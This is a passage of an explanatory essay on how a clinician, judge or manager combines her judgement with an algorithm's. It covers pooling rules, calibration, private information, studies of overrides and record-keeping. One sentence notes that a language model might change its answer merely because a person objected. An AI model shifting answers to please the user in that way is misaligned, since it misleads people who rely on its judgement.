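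This calculation assumes that the clinician's answer is independent of the system's output once we know whether the patient is sick. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes the same assumption in Kerrigan and colleagues' method.

### Pooling 30% and 80%

The clinician in the scan case gave a probability rather than just a verdict, so she can combine it with the algorithm's. A *pooling rule* is a formula that combines two probabilities for the same event into one. The simplest is the average, which turns 30% and 80% into 55%.

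The other common rules use odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The clinician's odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the system's are 0.8/0.2, or 4. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the two is the square root of their product, about 1.31, which corresponds to a probability of 57%.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a rule that multiplies the odds without taking the root. (A "credence" is a degree of belief expressed as a probability.) Multiplying 0.43 by 4 gives odds of about 1.71, or a probability of 63%. This simple version is suitable if the disease has a *base rate* of 50%, meaning half of the patients who get this scan have it.

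If the base rate is different, both the clinician and the system presumably took it into account before they looked at the scan. Multiplying their odds would then count it twice, so one has to divide by the prior odds, the odds that correspond to the base rate:

pooled odds = clinician's odds × system's odds / prior odds

A base rate of 10% corresponds to prior odds of 1/9. Dividing 1.71 by 1/9 gives about 15.4, or a probability of 94%.

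Easwaran and colleagues explain the correction with an example of friends planning a day at the beach in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. If one friend says she is 80% confident of sun, she has told the others nothing new. They should become more confident if her figure is above 80% and less confident if it is below.

The clinician's 30% and the system's 80% can combine to make 94% because both are above the base rate of 10%. Something on the scan made the clinician think this patient was three times as likely to be sick as the average one. In terms of odds, the clinician's reading multiplied the base rate of 1/9 by about 3.9, and the system's multiplied it by 36. If the two rely on separate evidence, both multipliers apply, and the patient is more likely to be sick than either reading alone would suggest. With a base rate of 30%, the clinician's reading would be neutral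 and the pooled figure would be 80%. With a base rate of 90%, both readings would count against disease, and the pooled figure would be 16%.

Easwaran and colleagues call this effect *synergy*. They borrow a case from David Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is correct and an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% confident. Averaging the two figures would make the first doctor slightly less confident after hearing that her colleague agrees. Multiplying their odds gives just over 99.8%, which is much more sensible.

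### Whether the evidence is separate

The 94% depends on two assumptions: the clinician and the system started from the same base rate, and their evidence is independent given the truth. The second assumption means that once we know whether the patient has the disease, learning the clinician's number would not help us predict the system's.

In the scan case, the two judgements are probably not independent, because both are based on the same scan. If the clinician's 30% and the system's 80% both reflect the same shadow, multiplying the odds counts that shadow twice.

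Easwaran and colleagues suggest that one might allow for this by raising each source's odds to a power below one. If five people's opinions overlap so much that they are worth only three independent ones, the power is 3/5. For two sources with completely overlapping evidence it is 1/2, which in the scan case gives the geometric mean of their odds. If the base rate is 10% and the power is applied to each source's change in odds from that rate, the combined probability for the clinician and the system is 57% with complete overlap and 94% with none. A power of 3/4, halfway between 1/2 and 1, gives 82%. Easwaran and colleagues don't claim to have a general formula for overlapping opinions, and the clinician has no obvious way to tell which power is right for her scan.

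They also suggest that when people interpret shared evidence differently, we should treat each person's number as a view about what the evidence supports, and pool those views rather than the probabilities of disease directly. This fits the scan case better. Suppose that the scan, correctly read, supports either 30% or 80%. If the clinician thinks the two readings are equally likely to be correct, her probability of disease should be their average, 55%. Whatever weight she gives each reading, the result can't fall outside the range from 30% to 80%. So a plain average can be right when the disagreement is only about how to read the scan.

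Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, likewise base the choice between rules on whether the opinions rest on shared or private information. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), multiplying opinions about objective chances, such as the bias of a coin, effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own. This is desirable if one lacks that evidence and a mistake if one already has it.

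Averaging does have a flaw unrelated to shared evidence, because the result can depend on the order in which the numbers are combined. Easwaran and colleagues imagine people with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 80%. Suppose these are the clinician, a colleague and the system. If the clinician averages her number with the colleague's and then averages the result with the system's, she gets 60%. If she starts with the system's, she gets 52.5%. Her opinion of the patient shouldn't depend on which number she received first. She could avoid this by collecting all the numbers and averaging them once, which gives 53%, but then she has to keep track of who has already influenced her. Multiplying the odds gives 63% in either order.

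*Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) turns this observation into a theorem. It considers someone who hears opinions on different questions one after another and adjusts the rest of her beliefs each time. The theorem covers pooling rules that treat both parties alike, leave two opinions of 50% at 50%, have no sudden jumps, and give a higher result when one party's probability rises while the other's stays at 50%. Multiplying the odds is the only such rule that guarantees the same final beliefs whatever order she hears the opinions in. But Pettigrew and Weisberg assume that the parties are equally competent and equally well informed, and they say the rule isn't always best. Their separate guide, *Geometric Pooling*, considers two arguments for the geometric rule, objecting to one and amending the other.

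The average, the geometric mean and the product all treat the two opinions equally, since each gives the same answer if the clinician and the system swap numbers. We therefore need another reason to choose between them.

### When the pooling rule changes the treatment

All the pooled figures are above 50%, the action threshold in the original scan case, so the clinician could treat the patient without deciding which rule is correct.

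Now suppose the treatment has worse side effects. Treating a patient with the disease produces a net benefit of 4, and treating a patient without it produces a net harm of 6. If the probability of disease is p, treating has an expected value of 4p − 6(1 − p). Withholding treatment counts as zero, so the action threshold rises to 6 / (4 + 6), or 60%.

| Pooling rule | Probability of disease | Expected value of treating | Action |
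|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 55% | −0.5 | Withhold |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 57% | −0.3 | Withhold |
| Product of the odds, base rate 50% | 63% | +0.3 | Treat |
| Product of the odds, base rate 10% | 94% | +3.4 | Treat |

The last two rows use the same rule and differ only in the assumed prevalence of the disease, which the hospital may be able to find out. Choosing between the first two rows and the rest is harder because it depends on how much the clinician's evidence overlaps with the system's, and she may not be able to tell.

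Track records can help if the dispute is about how to read the scan. Suppose again that the correct reading is either 30% or 80%, and let x be the probability that it is the system's. The pooled figure is then 0.8x + 0.3(1 − x), which is above 60% when x is above 60%. Equal trust in the two readings isn't enough to justify treatment, but a moderately better record for the system would be. (The 61%, 67% and 86% from the disagreement formula are not quite the right numbers to use for x, because they tell her who is right about the disease and not whose probability is better supported.)

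### Why good calibration does not settle it

All these rules take the 30% and the 80% at face value. A source is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the frequencies. For example, of the patients whose scans a calibrated system rates at 80%, 80% have the disease. If both sources are calibrated, one might expect there to be a correct way to combine their numbers.

Calibration alone doesn't show how likely a disease is when the clinician and the system conflict. Suppose the system gives 100 patients an 80% chance of having the disease, and 80 of them have it. The clinician gives 100 patients a 30% chance, and 30 of them have it. Both are perfectly calibrated. Twenty patients are in both groups, so the system gives them 80% and the clinician gives them 30%. The share of those 20 who are sick could be anywhere from none to all. If none are, then all of the system's other 80 patients are sick,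 as are 30 of the clinician's other 80. If all 20 are, then 60 of the system's other 80 are sick, as are 10 of the clinician's other 80.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers fixed rules that turn two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. It proves that essentially the only way to guarantee that a rule is never less accurate than the least accurate source is to follow the same source every time. Averaging the probabilities can be less accurate than every source, and so can siding with whoever is more confident. The one exception is that a rule can defer to a source that is completely certain, since a calibrated source that gives 0% or 100% is always right. The paper suggests that one party could therefore have the main responsibility for deciding, while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes.

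This is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that averaging usually does badly, and it counts all errors equally, unlike a clinician with payoffs of 4 and 6. But it shows that any benefit from pooling has to come from something other than calibration. Peng and colleagues identify two things that make combination work in other settings: independence, which the product of the odds assumes, and data on how the sources' predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes.

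If the clinician had the second kind of data, she wouldn't need a pooling rule. She could look up the past scans on which she gave about 30% and the system about 80%, and see what share of those patients turned out to be sick. That share would already reflect the base rate, the overlap between her evidence and the system's, and any bad calibration.

There may be few such scans. Suppose she finds 20, and 13 of the patients were sick. That is 65%, just above her threshold, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 85%. Even if she counted every kind of disagreement, two sources that disagree on only 7% of scans would have to read almost 300 to produce 20 disagreements, and someone would have to find out whether each of those 20 patients was sick.

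With less data, she can at least correct each source separately. Suppose that, in past records, only 60% of the patients the system rated 80% likely to be sick were actually sick. She should then put 60% into the formula. With a base rate of 50%, the combined probability falls from 63% to 39%, and she should withhold treatment. With a base rate of 10%, it falls from 94% to 85%, and she should still treat. Her own 30% may need a similar correction, but this is harder because doctors seldom write down a probability for each scan and check it later.

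### Which past cases to count

Every figure so far depends on a *reference class*, the group of past cases used to judge the present one. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* gives a simplified example in which a clinician and an algorithm assess knee pain from X-rays. The clinician correctly assesses 90% of white patients and 70% of Black patients, and the algorithm correctly assesses 70% of white patients and 90% of Black patients. If the two groups are the same size, the clinician and the algorithm are equally accurate overall. But if their errors are independent within each group, the disagreement formula implies that the algorithm is right in 79% of conflicts over Black patients and 21% of conflicts over white patients.

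The article favors having the clinician defer to the algorithm when her own confidence is low and the algorithm's is high. It doesn't recommend sending Black patients to the algorithm and white patients to the clinician, which it describes as degrading.

A clinician can start with the system's record in a broad class of conflicts and give a narrow class more weight as it grows, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. Suppose the system has been right in 67% of all conflicts, but in only one of five conflicts over scans from a newly installed machine. If she treats the overall record as worth 20 cases, her estimate for the new machine is (0.67 × 20 + 1) / 25, or about 58%. The 20 reflects her judgement of how much the system's record varies between machines. If she thought it varied a lot, she would use a smaller number and trust the system less on the new machine.

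The hardest cases are those unlike anything in the system's training and test data, such as a wolf on grass for the snow-reliant classifier in Babushkina's example. The human's advantage may also be much larger in an unusual group than in ordinary patients. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a program on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, an inherited condition that makes bones break easily. At least five radiologists contradicted the program in 86 instances, and the radiologists were right in 76 (88%). A single clinician shouldn't assume she would be right as often, because agreement among several radiologists is better evidence than one person's judgement. But anyone relying on the program's record with other children would have had little warning of this result.

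### When there is no reliable record

The clinician can use track records to decide which judgement to trust without assuming that her own is right, because the records don't depend on her reading of the current scan. They lose this advantage if the people who compiled them relied on one side's judgement to decide which side was right.

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared a program's findings with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans and found at least one discrepancy in 546. Another radiologist reviewed the discrepancies and sided with the original report in all but two of the examinations. The program may have been wrong almost every time, or the reviewer may have shared the first radiologist's habits, such as overlooking certain things. The count is consistent with both explanations. A biopsy or a year of follow-up would be a more neutral check, though neither is available for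 every patient.

Some recorded conflicts are hardly disagreements. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software flagged discrepancies in 5,289 of 25,104 cases, and an external radiologist found only 47 examinations with clinically relevant findings that the original report had missed. Some of the other discrepancies came from phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the software flagged because the report didn't list each finding separately. The radiologist who wrote that phrase may not have disagreed with the software about anything, so the 47 cases don't show that the software is wrong in 99% of genuine conflicts.

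Clinicians often have no proper record of their own accuracy. A doctor who sends a patient home may never learn that he was admitted to another hospital a week later, so her missed diagnoses can go uncounted, while further tests reveal her false alarms. She could instead use the record of similar doctors. A junior resident, for example, could start from the figures for junior residents rather than consultants. She would still have to ask whether she was typical of that group, and people tend to judge themselves too favourably.

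The clinician can still compare her judgement with the system's if she doesn't know her exact error rate. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to err on 5% of scans or on 25%. The system errs on 10%, and their errors are independent in either case. If her rate is 5%, only she errs on 4.5% of scans and only the system errs on 9.5%. If it is 25%, the figures are 22.5% and 7.5%. On average, only she errs on 13.5% and only the system errs on 8.5%, so the system has a 61% chance of being right when they disagree. The chance would be the same if she knew her error rate was 15%, the average of the two.

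## When the person knows something the system does not

An algorithm's track record describes past cases, and the clinician may know something that makes the present case different. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should predict that he will stay home, however accurate the formula has been, because its inputs don't include the broken leg.

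Facts that the person has and the system did not receive are *private information*. They offer a way around the sceptical argument, which assumed that the clinician could only compare the reliability of the two sources or the reasons behind their judgements. The observer instead relies on a fact the formula did not receive, so he can admit that the formula usually predicts cinema visits better than he does and still bet against it tonight. He doesn't beg the question, because even someone who trusted the formula completely would accept his reason, as with the mixed-up scans.

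In the scan case, the clinician and the system both had only the scan. Suppose now that she also knows the patient once had an operation near the shadow, while the system still receives only the image. This may justify an override, depending on whether the fact is really missing from the inputs, how strongly it bears on the disease, and whether she is only using it to explain away an output she dislikes.

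### Whether the fact is really missing

Even with an opaque system, the clinician can check what information it receives. The operation is missing from the system's inputs, whereas the shadow is on the image it received. If she suspects that the system misread the shadow, she is back to the original disagreement.

A fact that is not among an algorithm's inputs can still affect its output through a related input. A bail algorithm may have no information about homelessness but use the number of earlier arrests, and homeless people may be arrested more often. A judge who raises the risk estimate for homelessness would then count part of its effect twice. The fact adds information only if it still predicts the outcome among cases that get the same output.

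### How strong the fact must be

The system's 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Suppose that, among patients whose scans it rates at 80%, 40% of the healthy ones and 5% of the sick ones have had such an operation. The operation is then eight times as common among the healthy patients. Dividing 4 by 8 gives odds of 0.5, or a probability of 33%, so with a threshold of 50% the clinician should withhold treatment. If the operation were only twice as common among the healthy patients, the odds would be 2 and the probability 67%, and she should treat.

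In general, a fact that counts against disease justifies an override only if it is more common among healthy patients than among those with the disease by a factor greater than the system's odds of disease divided by the odds at the action threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the factor is four for an output of 80% and nine for an output of 90%. If the output is 80% but the threshold is only 20%, because a missed disease would be much worse than a needless treatment, the factor is 16. A broken leg easily meets such a standard when the prediction is about a cinema visit, but most facts a clinician might mention about a patient probably don't.

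This calculation starts from the system's 80% and gives no weight to the clinician's own reading of the image. If she had already pooled the two readings and got 57%, a much weaker fact would be enough, one just over 1.3 times as common among healthy patients. But she should check that her original 30% didn't already take the operation into account, or she will count it twice.

### Whether it is only an excuse

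Almost every patient has something unusual about him, so a clinician who looks for a reason to reject an output will usually find one. The operation is still real even though she remembered it only after seeing the 80%, but she looked only for reasons the figure might be too high. The patient may also have a family history of the disease, which she would have remembered just as easily if the system had given 10% and she had suspected disease herself.

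She can ask whether she would have mentioned the operation if the output had agreed with her. It is better if she lists the relevant facts before she sees the output, when she doesn't yet know which will be convenient.

A more radical view is that every person is an exception. Meehl quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who thought it a fallacy to reason that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport was right that there may be more to learn about this delinquent. But until someone learns it, the delinquent's uniqueness is no reason to lower the estimate rather than raise it.

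### Too many broken legs

Meehl also warned that people find too many broken legs, which can do a lot of damage even if they never miss a real one. Suppose a formula is right in 90% of ordinary cases, but three cases in 100 involve a real broken leg, and in those it is always wrong. Someone who overrides it in just those three gets three more predictions right. But if she also thinks she sees a broken leg in 12 ordinary cases, she turns about 11 correct predictions into errors and corrects about one. Overall, she gets about seven more cases wrong than the formula would have alone. To do better than the formula, she would have to override it in no more than three ordinary cases.

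Having more information than a formula doesn't guarantee better predictions. In a 1943 study, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted the grades of 162 first-year students from their high school rank and aptitude test score. The counsellors also had interviews and several other tests, but the equation still did slightly better. The counsellors relied too heavily on rank and aptitude score and made no systematic use of the rest.

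Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) combined 67 studies comparing mental health practitioners' predictions with statistical ones. In the most rigorous group of studies, the statistical methods were 13% more accurate, though the difference varied with the kind of prediction and the amount of information available. These figures compare people with formulas across all cases, so they don't measure whether people can pick the right exceptions. Measuring that requires looking at what happens when people see a recommendation and go against it.

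### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Herbert, the manager who disagreed with his company's system about April, had only one case to think about. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers about 91,000 people hired by 445 managers at 15 firms. The jobs were low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call centre work. An algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red based on an online questionnaire. Managers saw the colour but could hire whomever they liked.

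The main measure of a good hire was how long the worker stayed. This mattered because the firms paid for several weeks of initial training, and the median worker left after only 99 days. The test carried useful information, since workers stayed about 25% longer after a location introduced it.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red one and left a yellow or green one unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

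This doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. It is also possible that some managers made more exceptions because their green applicants happened to be weak. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at green applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. They stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired before them from the same pool, though that estimate is imprecise. Compared with red applicants hired as exceptions, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. (The comparison leaves out everyone whom the managers never hired, and they may have been different.)

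The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned her down looks as if she had overruled the test. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues considered only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where a yellow hire is less likely to mean that every green applicant had declined. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays to get more productive workers, but in the firms that measured output per hour, exceptions brought no noticeable gain.

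A manager filling a more complex job may have more useful private information. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers recognised good scientific proposals that CVs and other numerical measures did not identify. The managers in their study hired for simple, solitary tasks and generally didn't supervise the people they chose, so they had few chances to learn that a hunch had been wrong.

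### Bail judges, and the few who beat the algorithm

A bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm added up points for age, criminal history and similar factors, and recommended release or detention. The judges went against 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

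The judges had plenty of information that the algorithm did not use. The report containing the recommendation also described the charges in detail and showed whether the defendant was homeless. A pretrial officer could add notes about threats to a victim or signs of mental illness.

Defendants whom the judges released against a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or get arrested than those they released in line with a recommendation. The judges may still have estimated the risks correctly but accepted more risk than the people who set the algorithm's cut-off, just as two clinicians can agree on a probability but differ on how high it must be before they act.

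Angelova and colleagues separated the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they compared how many of those released got into trouble with how many would have if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who was more lenient than the algorithm but ranked defendants' risk the same way would get the same result as the algorithm.

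Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly everyone in the lower-risk groups. Those defendants' behavior shows roughly how lower-risk defendants in general behave when released. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from these judges' cases to estimate what the algorithm would have achieved.

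An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points.

The algorithm was only slightly better than releasing everyone, and the judges still did worse. If the court had released every defendant, an estimated 14.7% would have missed court or been arrested. If it had released only those the algorithm recommended, the figure would have been 13.8%. Among the defendants the judges actually released, it was 15.9%.

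The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and in similar cases, and they had no more years of experience. The only background characteristic that made a clear difference was police work. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The differences between judges weren't just luck, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped to predict her results in the second half.

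The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the information the original algorithm had. It imitated what the judges did with that shared information and left out everything else. The better judges outperformed their imitations, so whatever else they took into account probably helped. The other judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that the additional factors they considered made their decisions worse.

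The details fit Meehl's warning. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors pretrial officers noted. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached far more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

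Angelova and colleagues describe this evidence about the causes as suggestive. They also couldn't reliably measure any single judge's performance, even with an average of about 610 cases per judge. A judge in that city who read the study would learn that she was probably in the 90%. If she had no other evidence about her overrides, that would be a good reason to follow the algorithm. Experience or confidence wouldn't be enough to put her in the better group.

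Two medical studies point in different directions. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from the guidelines for a heart rhythm disorder were not justified by measurable differences in how patients responded to treatment. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

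Much of this evidence is fairly old. Hoffman and colleagues published their study in 2018, and the cases in Angelova and colleagues' 2025 paper end in March 2020. Both studies concern scoring systems with fixed inputs, so a manager or judge who knew a relevant fact the system lacked had no way to enter it. Someone using a language model can describe the fact and ask again, which may resolve the conflict. However, the model might change its answer only because the person objected, so they should state the fact without revealing which answer they want. Neither study shows how well people override language models.

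### Giving the output the wrong weight

A clinician can know a relevant fact that the algorithm doesn't and still make a worse decision because she gives the algorithm's output too much or too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) experimentally varied what professional radiologists saw. Contextual information, which the AI didn't have, improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average.

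Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own information. These errors can shift an estimate in opposite directions. Suppose the base rate in the scan case is 50% and the clinician's evidence overlaps completely with the system's, so that the right pooled figure is 57%. If she treats the two as independent, she multiplies their odds and gets 63%, which is too high. If she also gives the system half the weight it deserves, its odds of 4 shrink to 2. Multiplying by her own odds of 0.43 gives about 0.86, or a probability of 46%. Underweighting the system has more than cancelled the error of assuming independence, and she withholds a treatment she should give.

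An accurate system therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate team. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it is usually best to give each case to either the human or the AI, and seldom to a human with AI assistance. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, later argued for a clear separation of roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

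Dividing up the cases removes the conflict from most of them, but a case that goes to the AI alone gets no benefit from what a radiologist knows about the patient. The radiologists did better when they had such contextual information. So before deciding where a case should go, someone still has to check whether anything known about the patient would override the AI's recommendation.

Psychologists had measured the weight people give to advice long before this, usually by asking for an estimate, showing the advice, and asking for a second estimate. The *weight on advice* is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves. If the clinician moves from 30% to 55% after seeing the system's 80%, she has given it a weight of 50%. In experiments with advice from other people, participants typically move only 30% to 35% of the way, although averaging their estimate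 with the advice would usually be more accurate.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice. Those who believed it came from an algorithm moved an average of 45% of the way toward the advice, while those who believed it came from other people moved 30%. In the scan case, giving the advice a weight of 30% would take the clinician's estimate to 45%, below her threshold, while a weight of 45% would take it to 52.5%, above the threshold.

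But people favoured the algorithm less when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, which is much closer to the clinician's situation. In another experiment, professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. These experiments are old and used small tasks, so we can infer little from them about how people treat current systems. They do show that the weight someone gives to advice can depend on its label, even though the label is no evidence of whether the advice is right.

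The form of the output matters too. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that the algorithm's predictions of risk hadn't changed. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, for example if it turns out badly.

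Elections have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of misconduct hardly changed. A judge may therefore follow a recommendation she disagrees with, so we can't tell from her decisions alone how risky she thought a defendant was.

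### Why experience may not help

When a clinician wrongly overrides a system, she often never finds out. Without that feedback, she can't learn from the mistake and trust the system more next time.

De Véricourt and Gurkan's *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know* (2023) presents a mathematical model in which a person supervises a machine that makes recommendations, for example about whether a patient needs a biopsy. If she follows a recommendation to do one, the result shows whether the machine was right, and she adjusts her trust in it. If she overrides the recommendation, there is no biopsy result to learn from, so her trust stays the same. She may therefore never discover that the machine is better than she is.

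As a simplified example, suppose a clinician thinks a new system is equally likely to be good or bad. When the system recommends a biopsy and she sees no need for one, the patient has cancer 80% of the time if the system is good and 30% if it is bad, so she puts the chance of cancer at 55%. If her threshold for a biopsy is 60%, she will override the recommendation. Without a biopsy she sees no result, so her estimate stays at 55% and she keeps overriding these recommendations, never learning whether the system is good.

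If her threshold were 50%, she would do the first biopsy. Suppose it finds no cancer. This happens 20% of the time even with a good system, but it makes it more likely that the system is bad, and her estimate for the next patient falls to 41%. That is below her threshold, so she starts overriding the system. Without further biopsies she gets no more results, so one unlucky case is enough to stop her learning whether the system is good. She hasn't been stubborn or irrational at any point if she considers only the patient in front of her and gives no value to what a biopsy would teach her.

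A judge's experience can also show her when she was too lenient, but not when she was too strict. If she releases a defendant, she may hear that he was arrested again, but if she detains him, she will never find out whether he would have returned to court without trouble. Similarly, a hiring manager can see how long her exceptions stayed, but seldom learns how the rejected applicants would have done. One-sided feedback may help explain why years of experience didn't distinguish the better bail judges from the others, though Angelova and colleagues did not test that explanation.

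### What to record

A clinician who wants to know whether her overrides help has to write some things down at the time:

- her own probability, before she sees the output
- the output
- any fact that she thinks the system lacks and considers important
- what she decided
- what turned out to be wrong with the patient, if anything.

She has to record her own probability before seeing the output because the output may change it, as the study by Shi and colleagues suggested. If she records only the final decision, she also won't be able to tell whether the output persuaded her or she merely went along with it.

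She should note the facts in every case, even when she agrees with the system. Suppose she has records of 50 patients who had an operation near the shadow and whom the system rated about 80% likely to be sick. If 35 of them were sick, the operation lowers the probability only to 70%, and she should stop treating it as a broken leg. If she had noted the operation only when she wanted to override the system, she might have remembered a few successes and missed this. Colleagues can combine their notes on the same kind of fact, which helps when it is rare. If a fact proves reliable, the developers can add it to the system's inputs so that nobody needs to override for that reason again.

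The simplest way to score her overrides is to count how often her decision was right and the system's was wrong. She should again count dismissed warnings separately from cases in which she acted without a warning. She would need about 200 overrides to have a good chance of telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one. The bail judges, who overrode 18% of recommendations, made only about 110 overrides each.

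She can learn more from each case by scoring the probabilities. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting disease as 1 and no disease as 0, so lower is better. Suppose her final estimate is 40% and the system's is 80%. If the patient is healthy, she scores 0.16 and the system scores 0.64. If the patient is sick, she scores 0.36 and the system scores 0.04. Comparing her average with the system's over many cases shows whether her adjustments improve on its output. The scores don't depend on her threshold for acting, so she won't look inaccurate merely because she is more cautious than the system's designers.

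None of this works if outcomes are missing for the cases in which she overrode the algorithm. She can follow up patients she didn't treat, and for some diseases a year is long enough. When a treated patient gets better, though, she may not know whether the treatment worked or the patient never had the disease. If follow-up can't settle it, her hospital could compare clinicians who see similar patients but have different thresholds for treating them, much as Angelova and colleagues did with judges.

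A more direct method is to let chance decide some of the closest calls. If the clinician's final figure is almost exactly at her threshold, she expects to lose very little by doing a biopsy she would narrowly have decided against, and she gets a result she would otherwise never have seen. A hospital would need ethical approval and probably the patients' consent. In a bail court, the same method would mean releasing a few defendants whom the judge was only slightly inclined to detain.

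## Comparing the reasons behind each judgement

If the clinician and a colleague read a scan differently, they can ask each other why before considering each other's track records. The colleague points to the shadow as a sign of disease, the clinician responds, and one of them may change her mind.

The clinician can accept that the shadow is a sign of disease but point to a stronger sign of health that *outweighs* it, such as calcium deposits typical of an old, healed infection. She can show that her colleague's reason doesn't apply, perhaps because the colleague opened last year's scan and the shadow has since disappeared. Or she can *undercut* the reason by showing that this shadow isn't evidence of disease, even if shadows like it usually are. This would be the case if the colleague saw the shadow correctly but the scanner puts one in that spot on every image.

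John Pollock, the philosopher who made undercutting a standard idea, gave the example of an object that looks red. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose your reason to think it is red, but you gain no evidence that it is some other colour.

The difference can affect treatment. Suppose the disease has a base rate of 50% and such shadows are four times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones, so the shadow raises the probability to 80%. If the calcium deposits are twelve times as common in healthy patients, and independent of the shadow once we know the diagnosis, they lower it to 25%. If the clinician instead learns that the scanner is faulty, the probability only returns to 50%. With an action threshold of 40%, rather than the 50% in the scan case, the clinician should withhold treatment after finding the deposits but still treat after finding the scanner fault.

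An exchange like this can settle a dispute without assuming that either doctor is right, because the two can agree about what they see in other patients' images from the same scanner even while they disagree about this patient.

### What a bare output leaves out

A clinician who sees only an algorithm's estimate of 80%, without the reasons for it, can still discover that it doesn't apply to her patient. For example, someone may have loaded the wrong scan, or the developers may have tested the system only on adults when the patient is a child. She can also weigh the estimate against her own reasons. But she doesn't know what the estimate is based on, so she may count the same shadow on the scan twice, once in her own reasons and once in the 80%.

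Undercutting the output is harder, because she has to know which features of the image produced it. Someone who discovered that Babushkina's classifier relies on snow would have undercut its classification of "dog" without gaining any evidence that the animal was a wolf. Nobody could discover the reliance on snow from the percentage alone.

The clinician also loses the chance to have her own reasons corrected. A colleague might tell her that the shadow can't be an artefact because it also appears on the side view. A figure of 80% gives her reason to doubt her reading, but doesn't show which part might be wrong.

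A clinician can question a program's recommendation without deciding whether the program has reasons of its own. One might object that it has none, while Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that explaining an output by the system's own practical reasons can be fitting. They start from the premise that we use such systems because they work so well for us. A smoke alarm has no reasons for going off, but someone who knows that steam can trigger it and sees steam pouring out of the bathroom can still discount the alarm as a sign of fire.

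### Whether an output is a good reason to believe

Babushkina argues that anyone making a decision that could harm others has a duty to examine an output before relying on it. In Babushkina's example, the person will adopt the animal only if it is a dog. The right choice depends on what the animal is, so she can only try to form a correct belief about that, and her belief rests entirely on the classifier's percentage. If the percentage is a good reason to believe that the animal is a dog, she has a good reason to adopt it. Otherwise, she doesn't have enough information to choose.

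This duty applies before the decision, whereas most discussion of responsibility for AI is about whom to blame afterwards. Babushkina points out that someone can be willing to take the blame for a wolf bite and still do nothing to prevent one.

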